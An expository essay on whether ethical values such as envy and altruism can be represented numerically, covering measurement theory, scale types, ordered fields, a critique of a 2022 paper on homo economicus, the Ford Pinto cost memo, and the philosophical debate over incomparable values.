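# Can ethical values be represented in a field of numbers?

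## What it means to represent something by numbers

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent things that are not numbers. It began with physical quantities such as length and weight, then extended to psychology, where researchers wanted to know whether a sensation could have a size. Ethics raises the same problem. Economists assign numbers to envy and altruism to predict how people will divide money, philosophers compare populations by their total well-being, and planners weigh one group's gains against another's losses. All of them then do arithmetic with the numbers. According to an argument published in 2022, such arithmetic is generally invalid because the numbers for envy and altruism do not form a "field" and no "homomorphism" links them to the real numbers. The argument depends on the exact definitions of these two terms.

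Suppose a survey asks people how much they envy a colleague's promotion, on a scale from 1 to 7. Lena answers 3 and Omar answers 5. The two answers add up to 8, but it is hard to say what fact about envy the 8 would represent. Nobody has described a way of combining Lena's envy with Omar's that corresponds to addition. Equal gaps between answers may not represent equal differences in envy either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 on such a scale marks the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

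Adding the lengths of rods, by contrast, corresponds to a physical operation, which is laying the rods end to end. A 3-metre rod and a 5-metre rod laid this way are together as long as an 8-metre rod.

### Structures and homomorphisms

A structure is a set of things together with relations among them or operations on them. "At least as long as" is a relation between rods, which can be tested by putting two rods side by side, flush at one end, and seeing which sticks out at the other. Laying rods end to end, which measurement theorists call concatenation, is an operation because it combines two rods into a third. The real numbers, with "greater than or equal to" and addition, form another structure.

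A homomorphism is a map from one structure to another that preserves the stated relations or operations. Write L(a) for the number that the map assigns to rod a, and a ○ b for rods a and b laid end to end. A good measure of length meets two conditions:

- a is at least as long as b exactly when L(a) ≥ L(b);
- L(a ○ b) = L(a) + L(b).

Length in metres meets both conditions, so the carpenter can add 3 and 5 on paper and know how far the rods will reach before laying them end to end. The map may give two rods the same number if they are equally long. A homomorphism that gives every object a different number is an isomorphism onto the numbers it uses.

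The particular numbers matter very little if the relations between them are the same. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, a survey for mathematical psychologists, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) compare the set 1, 3, 5, 7, ordered by "less than or equal to", with the set 1, 4, 20, −5, ordered by "greater than or equal to". The two have the same structure, because matching 1 with 20, 3 with 4, 5 with 1 and 7 with −5 gives every relation in one set a counterpart in the other.

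Numbers can also represent rod lengths using multiplication instead of addition. If we give each rod the number 2 raised to the power of its length in metres, a 3-metre rod gets 8, a 5-metre rod gets 32, and the two laid end to end get 256, which is 8 × 32. Longer rods still get higher numbers, but laying rods end to end now corresponds to multiplying their numbers. People use the additive version because it is convenient. So the question "can numbers represent envy?" is incomplete until someone specifies which relations and operations on envy should match which relations and operations on numbers.

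Unless the question specifies which numerical relations may be used, the answer is trivially yes. Suppes and Zinnes note that every finite or countable collection, whatever its relations, matches some numerical system. Suppose that Lena envies Omar, Omar envies Ruth and Ruth envies Lena. Label them 1, 2 and 3, and invent a relation among numbers that holds from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 1 and nowhere else. The match is perfect but useless, because the familiar facts about 1, 2 and 3 (that 3 is the largest, or that 1 + 2 = 3) correspond to nothing about the three people. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, a paper on whether well-being can be summed across individuals, Nebel (2023) similarly says that any operation on assigned numbers represents some relation, and that the task is to find out which.

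Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, suggest that numerical representation seems possible for variables where people have a clear sense of "greater than". Envy offers a starting point, because people do call one person more envious than another. How much numbers can represent about envy depends on what structure it has beyond this ranking.

### Scales and the changes they allow

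In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years and ended about as divided as they began. One of them argued that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations meant. This is the same objection as the one to "3 + 5" for envy, applied to sensations such as loudness.

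The committee's test case was a loudness scale from a 1938 book on hearing. Stevens, who co-wrote the book, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. They differ in which changes to the numbers would leave the scale serving its purpose as well as before.

| Scale | Example | Allowed changes | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
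|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Topaz is harder than gypsum | Two steps on the scale are equal |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | One rise in temperature is twice another | One temperature is twice another |
| Ratio | Metres | Multiply by a positive number | One rod is twice as long as another | A rod's length is the number 3 |

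The Mohs scale, which the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs introduced in 1812, ranks minerals by which of them scratch which. Talc is 1, gypsum 2, topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The numbers for gypsum and topaz add up to diamond's, but, as Nebel observes, diamond's hardness is in no sense the sum of theirs. Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal differences in hardness either. A grinding test, based on how much material a mineral loses, puts topaz at 175, corundum at 1,000 and diamond at 140,000, so the step from 9 to 10 covers a far larger difference than the step from 8 to 9.

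Mohs hardness numbers are ordinal because the scratch test yields only an order. Other tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow ratio scales of hardness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. By the same reasoning, a crude questionnaire about envy cannot show whether envy is merely ordinal. Narens (1981) remarks that assuming a particular type of scale for a variable already involves empirical assumptions about that variable.

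Celsius carries more information than Mohs, because equal differences in degrees represent equal differences in temperature. But its zero, the freezing point of water, is a convention. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, which is clear in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 140 and 86. The temperatures of two systems at 2 °C also do not sum to 4 °C. According to Nebel, the 4 represents the sum of the two systems' differences from the freezing point of water, which is not a sum of temperatures. Length has a natural zero, so only the unit is a convention, and ratios of lengths are the same in metres and feet.

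Suppes and Zinnes turned this into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed change of the numbers in it. Suppose the highest temperatures on three days are 1, 2 and 2 degrees on some interval scale. It is then true that the first two add up to more than the third. If we move the zero so that every reading falls by one, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the statement is false. The weather hasn't changed but the truth of the statement has, so the statement is meaningless.

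Interval-scale numbers can still be added in some statements. Checking whether "January's average high exceeded February's" requires adding temperatures, but the answer doesn't depend on the temperature scale, because moving the zero shifts both averages equally and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether an operation is admissible depends on the whole statement as well as the type of scale.

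If the answers to the envy survey are only ordinal, even a comparison of averages can fail the test. Suppose two people in one office answer 1 and 5, and two in another answer 2 and 3. The first office has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But relabeling the 5 as 3.5 keeps everyone in the same order and lowers the first office's average to 2.25, so the claim that the first office is more envious on average fails. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and he did not want to ban the practice, since it often led to fruitful results. But he warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

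Adding scores for two different things can also produce a ranking that depends on the choice of units, even when each thing has a ratio scale of its own. If one person weighs 70 kilograms and is 180 centimetres tall, and another weighs 75 kilograms and is 170 centimetres tall, weight plus height gives 250 for the first and 245 for the second. With the heights in metres, the totals are 71.8 and 76.7, so the second person ranks higher. Adding a score for envy to a score for altruism has the same problem unless something fixes the two units relative to each other.

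An operation can pass the test without corresponding to anything. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Nebel gives the example of ranking people by the logarithm of their height. The ranking is the same in inches and in metres, but nobody has such a thing as the logarithm of their height, so the ranking represents only who is taller.

Another, older worry is whether a word like "envy" picks out one definite thing to measure. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) argues that a measurer has to define the concept, choose a representation that suits it and find a procedure that suits the representation. It also argues that many everyday concepts, including human welfare and poverty, are loose clusters of features with no common core, and that interval and ratio scales are inappropriate for them. A researcher can make such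 a concept precise enough to measure by narrowing it, but this drops part of what people meant by it. Envy and justice look like candidates for such narrowing, so they need careful definition, but some part of them may still have a measurable structure.

### Groups, fields and ordered fields

The terms "group" and "field" come from algebra, and they describe what can be done inside a set.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The result doesn't depend on how the members are bracketed, one neutral member leaves the others unchanged, and every member has an inverse that cancels it. The integers form a group under addition. Rods do not form a group under concatenation, because joining one rod to another always adds length, so no rod is neutral or has an inverse.

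A field is a set with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. The fractions form a field, but the whole numbers do not, because 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number.

An ordered field is a field with a complete ranking in which, if x is greater than y, then x + z is greater than y + z for every z, and xz is greater than yz for every positive z. The real numbers are an ordered field. The complex numbers are also a field, but no ranking makes them an ordered one, because they include a number i whose square is −1. In an ordered field, the square of any nonzero element is positive. Since 1 is its own square, 1 is positive, so −1 is negative and cannot be a square.

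Whether values such as envy and altruism are themselves elements of a field is a separate question from whether some map carries their structure into numbers. Rods, for example, do not form a field, because there is no negative rod and multiplying a length by a length gives an area. Without negatives, they do not even form a group. Yet length in metres is the standard example of successful measurement. Suppes and Zinnes say explicitly that the homomorphism required for measurement does not have to match the objects to the real number system with all its operations, only to numbers under the particular relations chosen for the purpose. So a proof that envy and altruism are not elements of a field would leave open whether numbers can represent their ranking, or some way of combining them. It would count against a calculation only if that calculation relied on the missing operations.

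The claim "no homomorphism exists" also needs to be more precise. If L assigns 0 to every rod, then L(a ○ b) = 0 = 0 + 0 = L(a) + L(b), so L preserves concatenation but measures nothing. Similarly, sending every member of any group to 0 gives a homomorphism into the real numbers under addition, so the claim that a group has no such homomorphism is, taken literally, always false.

Requiring a map to preserve strict order rules out assigning 0 to every object. This zero map does not preserve "longer than", because 0 is not greater than 0. It does preserve "at least as long as" in one direction, since 0 ≥ 0 is true whenever rod a is at least as long as rod b. In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) distinguishes a plain homomorphism, which only has to carry a relation among the objects over to the numbers, from a strong one, which must also allow the inference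 back from the numbers to the objects. The zero map is not a strong homomorphism, since 0 ≥ 0 holds even when a is shorter than b. A useful representation of values must therefore give a strictly higher number to whatever is strictly greater, and must preserve any operation that the later arithmetic uses. Anyone who denies that values can be represented has to show that no such map exists.

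## The argument that envy and altruism do not form a field

Lunkenheimer, Kracklauer and colleagues (2022), in *Homo economicus to model human behavior is ethically doubtful and mathematically inconsistent*, deny that any such map exists for envy or altruism. Their paper, an economics preprint, begins with *homo economicus*, the imaginary person who cares mainly about their own gain. Real people often behave differently. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes a split of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, and the results do not fit pure self-interest. Some economists repair the model by giving envy, altruism or a sense of social justice a number and including it in the calculation. Lunkenheimer and colleagues find this ethically doubtful, and they also argue that it is mathematically invalid:

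1. Calculating with values requires adding and multiplying them, so the values must form a field.
2. Every field that is usable for this purpose is the real numbers, or a part of them, under other names.
3. No homomorphism carries envy, altruism and the like into the real numbers.
4. So any calculation with numbers for envy or altruism is invalid or arbitrary.

The demand for a field is too strong, as the example of the rods illustrates. Amounts of money can be added, but they do not form a field either, because 3 euros times 2 euros is not an amount of money. Accountants multiply an amount of money by a plain number, such as 12 monthly payments of 50 euros. Engineers likewise add forces as arrows in three-dimensional space, although a force times a force is not a force. Mathematicians call a structure that allows addition and scaling by the elements of some field a vector space, and much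 ordinary calculation needs nothing more.

### The investment game

The paper's main example is a game in which two players each choose between investing and staying at home. The paper represents envy as a number, 1.5 in this game, that the player who is ahead gains and the player who is behind loses.

| Outcome | Profits | Profits adjusted for envy |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay home | 4 each | 4 each |
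| Only one invests | 3 for the investor, 2 for the other | 4.5 for the investor, 0.5 for the other |
| Both invest | 2 each | 2 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Without envy, both staying home is an equilibrium, because a player who invests alone drops from 4 to 3. With envy, that player rises from 4 to 4.5, so both staying home is no longer an equilibrium. Any envy number above 1 has this effect. Once both invest, neither switches back, because doing so would lower their payoff from 2 to 0.5. The players end up with 2 each instead of 4.

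Lunkenheimer and colleagues conclude that an economist can calculate a stable equilibrium that does not exist, because human values differ so widely. This is true in the sense that an economist who assumes that nobody is envious will predict that both players stay home, and will be wrong if the players are envious enough. But that is a factual mistake about the players. It is like a carpenter's misreading of a tape measure, which doesn't count against the arithmetic of lengths.

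Even without envy, the game has a second equilibrium. If both players invest, each receives 2, and a player who stays home instead still receives 2. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this outcome meets the paper's own definition of an equilibrium. It is fragile because staying home is never worse than investing and is better if the other player also stays home. Envy makes this equilibrium firm and removes the other one.

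It is also doubtful that envy destroys the equilibrium in which each player gets 4. People usually feel envy towards someone who has more than they do. If only the player who is behind feels anything, that player gets 0.5 and the lone investor gets just the 3 of profit, so nobody wants to leave the equilibrium, however large the envy number is. The 1.5 that the investor gains from being ahead destroys the equilibrium, and most people would call this rivalry or gloating.

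More importantly for the algebra, none of these results depends on adding envy to money. An equilibrium in which the players do not randomise depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. We can replace 4.5, 4, 2 and 0.5 with 100, 10, 1 and 0, and both players will still invest. The economist only needs to know whether a player would rather have 3 and be ahead or have 4 and be level, and could find out by offering people the choice. Equilibria in which players choose at random depend on more than a ranking, because the players then compare average payoffs, but this game has no such equilibria.

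Lunkenheimer and colleagues' better objection is that such models explain behaviour in hindsight but predict little. If both players stay home, the economist can report that envy was below 1, and if both invest, that it was above 1. A number chosen this way fits any outcome. Economists can avoid this problem by estimating the number from one set of choices and using it to predict another. Only experiments, not a theorem about fields, can show whether this works.

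### Which fields fit inside the real numbers

The claim that every usable field is the real numbers renamed resembles a true theorem about complete ordered fields. An ordered field is complete if every nonempty set of its elements that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. Any complete ordered field is the real numbers under other names. Without completeness, there are many other fields, and some do not fit inside the real numbers.

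The simplest examples are finite fields. One consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with each sum or product replaced by its remainder after division by 5. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 1, so 2 and 3 are reciprocals. Since 4 × 4 = 1, 4 is its own reciprocal, as is 1. Division by any number except 0 is therefore possible, and the five numbers form a field. A homomorphism of fields preserves addition and multiplication and sends 1 to 1. Since 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 in this field, a homomorphism into the real numbers would make 5 equal to 0, which is impossible.

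Finite fields have no ranking that respects addition, so one could object that they are not usable for ethics. If 1 is above 0, adding 1 repeatedly should lead ever higher, but in a finite field it leads back to 0. This objection does not apply to the rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials such as (x² + 1)/(x − 3). With real coefficients they form a field, written R(x). We can rank one function above another if its value is greater for every sufficiently large x. This ranking respects addition and multiplication by positive elements, so R(x) is an ordered field. It is not Archimedean, because the function x ranks above every constant, and so above any sum of 1s, however many we add.

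R(x) does not fit inside the real numbers, even if we ignore its ranking. The proof takes three steps:

- A homomorphism of fields never sends a nonzero element to 0, because the images of an element and its reciprocal must multiply to 1.
- A homomorphism from the real numbers to themselves leaves every number where it is. It fixes 1 and therefore every fraction. It also preserves order, because the positive numbers are exactly the squares of nonzero numbers. If it moved some number, there would be a fraction between the old position and the new one, and the number would have crossed a fraction that stayed put.
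- Suppose now that a homomorphism carries R(x) into the real numbers. It leaves the constants alone and sends x to some real number c. But it also sends the constant c to c, so it sends x − c to 0. Since x − c is not 0 in R(x), this is a contradiction.

If the coefficients are fractions instead of real numbers, the resulting smaller field does fit inside the reals. For example, x can be replaced with π, because π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with such coefficients. However, this map does not preserve the ranking in which x exceeds every constant, since π is less than 4.

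An ordered field fits into the real numbers with its ranking intact exactly when it is Archimedean, meaning that each of its elements is smaller than some whole number. The reals have this property, so any ordered field inside them does too. Conversely, suppose an ordered field is Archimedean and a is less than b. Some whole number n is larger than 1/(b − a), so 1/n is smaller than the gap between a and b, and some multiple of 1/n lies between them. Every element therefore has its own position among the fractions. Sending each element to the real number in the same position preserves order, addition and multiplication.

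Lunkenheimer and colleagues also assume that a two-dimensional field must be the complex numbers. This is correct when "two-dimensional" means that two real coordinates describe each element. Take an element u outside the reals. With only two dimensions, 1, u and u² cannot be linearly independent, so u solves a quadratic equation with real coefficients. Completing the square gives another element outside the reals, whose square is a real number. That number must be negative, because all square roots of zero and of positive reals are themselves real. Rescaling then gives an element whose square is −1, which is the complex number i.

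If the coordinates are fractions, the claim is false. The numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, form a field. The product of a + b√2 and c + d√2 is (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2, and the reciprocal of a + b√2 is (a − b√2)/(a² − 2b²). The denominator is 0 only when a and b are both 0, because √2 is not a fraction. This field is two-dimensional over the fractions, but it lies within the real numbers and is ordered in the same way. So a pair of scores, say 3 for envy and 2 for hate, can be combined into the single real number 3 + 2√2 without losing either score. The weight of √2 on hate would be arbitrary, but that problem concerns what the combined number means and is not caused by having two dimensions.

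The complex numbers cannot form an ordered field, because −1 is a square among them, but only multiplication causes the problem. We can rank complex numbers by their first coordinate and break ties by the second, and adding the same number to any two of them doesn't change their order. We can therefore rank and add pairs of values in this way if we don't need to multiply one pair by another.

The paper ends its mathematics with John Conway's surreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Lunkenheimer and colleagues write that one can only speculate whether these numbers could make ethics calculable. Contrary to their paper, the surreal numbers do form a densely ordered field. The entry *surreal number* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes them as an ordered field that contains a copy of every ordered field small enough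 to be a set. The order is dense, meaning that another number lies between any two, because (a + b)/2 lies between a and b in any ordered field. The surreal numbers are, however, too numerous to form a set, which is why some mathematicians write "Field" with a capital letter.

If values form an ordered field, they fit into the surreal numbers even when they do not fit into the reals. But using a larger number system does not provide a way to combine two people's envy.

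### Examples in place of a proof

The remaining claim is that no homomorphism maps envy into the real numbers. Lunkenheimer and colleagues give examples in which adding numbers for feelings seems senseless, but they do not prove the claim. The examples involve hormone levels, one person's envy of two people at once, and the sum of envy and hate.

"Envy" can refer to at least two relations. "Lena envies Omar" relates one person to another, and this kind of envy can form a circle, as in the earlier example with Ruth. Numbers ordered by "greater than" cannot represent a circle, because Lena's number would have to be greater than itself. "Lena is more envious than Omar" compares two amounts of envy. The circle does not rule out this comparison, since the three people may well differ in how envious they are.

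A homomorphism for "more envious than" is easy to construct if people's envy can be ranked. In any finite group with a complete ranking without cycles, each person can be assigned the number of people who are less envious, so that the more envious of two people always gets the higher number. This would not justify adding the numbers, but it refutes the claim that no homomorphism to the real numbers exists. Defending the claim for rankings would require finding people whose envy cannot be ranked, which is a different argument.

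The case of hormones concerns only one possible scale for envy. Suppose that envy raises the level of some hormone in the blood. A doubled level need not mean doubled envy, and stress might produce the same level. The hormone level would then be a poor measure of envy, but this would not rule out other ways of assigning numbers to it.

Envy of two people at once at least suggests an operation. Suppose that Lena's envy of Omar has strength 3, her envy of Ruth has strength 4, and her envy when she thinks of both has strength 5. The squares of these strengths add, since 9 + 16 = 25, although the strengths themselves do not. If all combinations followed this pattern, the squared strengths would be an additive scale. An additive scale could therefore exist even though the original strengths do not add.

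Other ways of combining envy would rule out a useful homomorphism. Suppose that envying two people is only as strong as envying the more enviable of them alone. If Lena envies Omar and Ruth equally, then envying both is only as strong as envying either. An additive scale f would need f(Omar) + f(Ruth) = f(Omar), so f(Ruth) would be 0, and so would f(Omar), because she envies them equally. If two people can be envied to each degree in this way, every strength of envy gets the number 0, and the scale cannot distinguish strong envy from weak. This proves that no useful homomorphism exists for that operation, but the paper does not establish that envy combines this way, or in any other way that would rule one out.

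Adding envy to hate raises the same problem with units as adding weight to height. Weight and height are still measurable, so the problem does not show that envy and hate are unmeasurable. It also does not affect a model that uses only one of the two feelings.

Colour, another of the paper's examples, shows why one bad choice of numbers proves little. Light with a wavelength of 650 nanometres looks red, and light of 530 nanometres looks green. Mixed in suitable amounts, they look yellow, but light of 1,180 nanometres, the sum of the two wavelengths, is invisible. So adding wavelengths does not represent mixing lights. Colour scientists instead describe a light by how much of each of three primary lights it takes to match it. When two lights mix, the mixture's three amounts are the sums of theirs. This represents colour successfully with three numbers instead of one, and without multiplying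 one colour by another.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Lunkenheimer and colleagues also cite a notorious Ford Motor Company calculation, which compared the $137 million cost of making vehicles safer with $49.5 million for the deaths, injuries and damage that the change would prevent. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures from Ford's internal memo, and the totals in the last column follow from them.

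| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | 11 | $137.5 million |

The memo became famous through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), an investigation of fires in the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. According to the article, Ford delayed safety improvements for years because this kind of analysis showed they were unprofitable. Most people who cite the memo take it for Ford's decision about the Pinto.

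Later scholarship does not support that reading. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, cites the legal scholar Gary Schwartz in reporting that the analysis dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear impacts. Ford prepared it because it expected a federal safety regulation, but lawyers used it in court as evidence of the company's disregard for life. The memo's heading refers to a rollover test, and its 12.5 million vehicles are about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had rejected about $9 worth of improvements to each Pinto because of their cost, but the memo's table does not record that decision.

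The accounts also differ on where the $200,000 came from. Mother Jones traces it to a 1972 report by the federal road safety agency, which put the cost of a death at $200,725. Viscusi traces it to the compensation that courts typically awarded to a dead person's estate. The close match with the agency's figure makes the first account more convincing. Either way, Viscusi considers the figure far too low. Court awards mostly replace lost income, whereas economists would use the value of a statistical life, derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put that value at $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote, or roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s prices.

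With the memo's other entries unchanged, the safety measure would have been worth its cost at any value above about $689,000 per death. The result is just as sensitive to the number of injuries. Ford assumed one burn injury for each death, but Mother Jones quotes a burn specialist who estimated ten. With ten injuries per death, the benefits rise to about $158 million and exceed the costs, even at $200,000 per death.

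These are serious objections to the memo, but none of them concerns fields. Each line multiplies a count by a price, and the total is a sum of dollars, so the calculation never multiplies one life by another. One can dispute the price, or whether any price for a death is acceptable. Someone who rejects all such prices does so for an ethical reason, which would still apply if the algebra were flawless.

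### Defining an operation before using it

Lunkenheimer and colleagues recommend returning to ethical concepts such as Kant's categorical imperative, or at most using "semi quantitative" approaches that sort people into knaves and knights, roughly the selfish and the public-spirited. Their argument does not show that this is necessary. But it does include a sound requirement that anyone who adds or multiplies numbers for envy first explain what the operation represents. This requirement does not depend on fields or on a proof that homomorphisms don't exist. Without such an explanation, the calculation supports no conclusion about envy unless the conclusion would be the same without the operation, as in the investment game.

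The envy number in that game can meet the demand. Suppose the profits are in euros and a player is indifferent between earning 3 while the other player earns 2 and both earning 4.5. We can then define the value of being ahead as 1.5 euros, the extra profit that would make up for losing the lead. The sum 3 + 1.5 then adds euros to euros, and choices between real payments can test it. The subtraction 2 − 1.5 needs its own test, because being behind by one euro might hurt more than being ahead by one euro pleases. The assumption that the number stays at 1.5 when the profits are a hundred times larger also needs testing.

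A number can represent altruism in a similar way. If Omar will give up at most 1 euro so that Ruth gains 2, each euro she gains is worth half a euro to him. Multiplying her gain by 0.5 has a clear meaning, because it converts her gain into his euros as an exchange rate converts dollars. But it will give wrong answers if Omar becomes less generous as the amounts grow.

Definitions of this kind cover only the operations they were made for. If Lena and Omar would each pay 1.5 euros to be ahead, together they would pay 3 euros. That sum does not by itself measure their total rivalry, because a rich person may pay more than a poor one for the same feeling.

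## Values that may not be rankable against each other

In the investment game, the economist only needs to know how each player ranks the outcomes. With values such as envy, even a ranking may be impossible. Suppose Lena feels mild envy every day, while Omar feels fierce envy twice a year. It is hard to say who is more envious, because there is no obvious way to decide how many mild episodes equal one fierce one.

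The ranking in an ordered field is complete, which means that for any two elements x and y, either x is at least as great as y or y is at least as great as x. Nebel lists completeness among the five axioms that are jointly necessary and sufficient for an additive scale like that of length. So if "more envious than" or "better than" leaves some pairs unranked, no single additive scale can represent it. Larger ordered fields, such as the surreal numbers, don't help, because they rank every pair too.

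### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that "better than" is incomplete starts with two options that are hard to compare. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher so that neither seems better, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

1. Neither the legal career nor the philosophical career is better than the other.
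2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

The last step relies on transitivity. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the raise would make the legal career better. Similarly, if two rods are equally long, adding a millimetre to one makes it longer than the other.

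Someone might object that one career really is better, although nobody can tell which. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. Suppose coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better to you than the coffee either. You have tried all three and are the authority on how they taste to you.

A sceptic could accept this about drinks but think careers are different, so Chang gives a second version of the argument that does not require a judgment about any particular salary. If we raise the lawyer's pay enough, the legal career becomes better than the philosophical one, and if we cut it enough, the legal career becomes worse. Chang assumes that one dollar cannot take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between, it is neither. Suppose the careers are equally good at that salary. Then fifty cents more would make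 the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But these two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption.

Anyone who believes in a complete ranking has to reject the assumption and accept that there is a salary, exact to the cent, at which a career in law becomes better than one in philosophy.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. They also use the terms differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while others distinguish them. In this section, two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

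In 1986 Joseph Raz turned the small-improvement pattern into a test for incomparability. On his view, the two careers are incomparable, and there is no further fact about how they compare. Raz also held that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), give the example of money and time with one's spouse, where part of having the relationship is believing that its value cannot be exchanged for money. This may explain why people refuse certain trades, but a refusal to compare two things does not prove that neither is better. It also has little bearing on the choice between law and philosophy, since people openly give up pay for more interesting work.

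Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they are still comparable. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor she names Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small change in one respect could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

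However, a small change can make two incomparable states comparable, as Chang's own example shows. Suppose that two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, and that we refuse to weigh one person's well-being against the other's. Neither state is better. If we raise the first person's 9 to 10 in the second state, it becomes 10 and 10, which is better than 10 and 9. Chang responds by limiting her principle to cases in which the relevant respects can be balanced against one another. But Raz's followers dispute that musical and sculptural creativity can always be balanced, so her argument is unlikely to persuade them.

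John Broome thinks the hard cases are vague. In a chapter of the book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares "better than" with "redder than". Some purples are neither clearly redder than a given orange nor clearly less red, because our idea of redness is not precise enough to decide. Philosophers often describe vagueness using "sharpenings", the acceptable ways of making a word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If every sharpening of "better" ranks the legal career against the philosophical career, but the sharpenings disagree about the ranking, it is definitely true that one career is better or they are equal, though none of these three possibilities is definitely true.

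Broome's original argument for this view used his collapsing principle. Roughly, if x is definitely not better than y, but y might be better than x, then y is definitely better than x. He now concedes that a counterexample by Luke Elson refutes it. Elson likes to take holidays in large countries and doesn't care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. That would require France to be definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

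Broome also argues for vagueness from gradation. As the lawyer's salary rises through the doubtful range, the legal career seems to get closer to being better than the philosophical one. Vagueness explains this easily, because each raise puts law ahead on more sharpenings. If the two careers were definitely incomparable throughout the range, a raise would not change how they compare until the salary reached the top of that range. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, since a defender of incomparability could explain the gradation differently.

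Chang's main objection to vagueness is that people can settle a vague question by decree. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if we stipulate that law is the better career, which career is better seems as open as before. This doesn't depend on high stakes. In Chang's example, a schoolteacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled which is more beautiful.

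### The case for a complete ranking

In *The case for comparability* (2022), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend completeness for all comparative words, including "better", "funnier" and "healthier". They first appeal to the way people readily conclude that Kyle's paper is better from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". This inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable, because neither would then be as good as the other.

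Their second argument uses another principle that sounds obvious, which is that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose that a legal career with a small raise is good, and the same career without the raise is not. By this principle, no philosophical career can be incomparable with both. If the philosophical career is good, it is better than the legal career without the raise. If it is not good, the legal career with the raise is better than it. The small-improvement argument therefore fails for these careers.

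This would matter little if it happened at only one salary, but the reasons for finding law and philosophy incomparable seem to apply just as much at the salary where a legal career becomes good. If, for every small raise, some philosophical career is incomparable with the legal career both before and after the raise, then no such raise can turn a legal career that is not good into a good one. Either all legal careers are then good or none are, which is absurd. Dorr and colleagues add that the same reasoning works for "very good" and "extremely good", so a believer in incomparability would have to make exceptions at many points on the scale.

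*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) rejects these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparability. The obvious way to resist the arguments is to deny that the principle holds close to the boundary between good and not good. A barely good legal career might not be better than a philosophical career that just misses being good, if their merits are very different. This reply is less plausible than it may first seem, because the principle sounds right even when we know nothing about the careers except that one is good and the other isn't.

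Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why the small-improvement argument is so convincing. They suggest that in hard cases people use "not" to mean "not definitely", as when someone says that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either. Read this way, the argument's premises are true but compatible with a complete ranking. They also point out that people use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs without believing that one more term of teaching would have made one CV better than the other.

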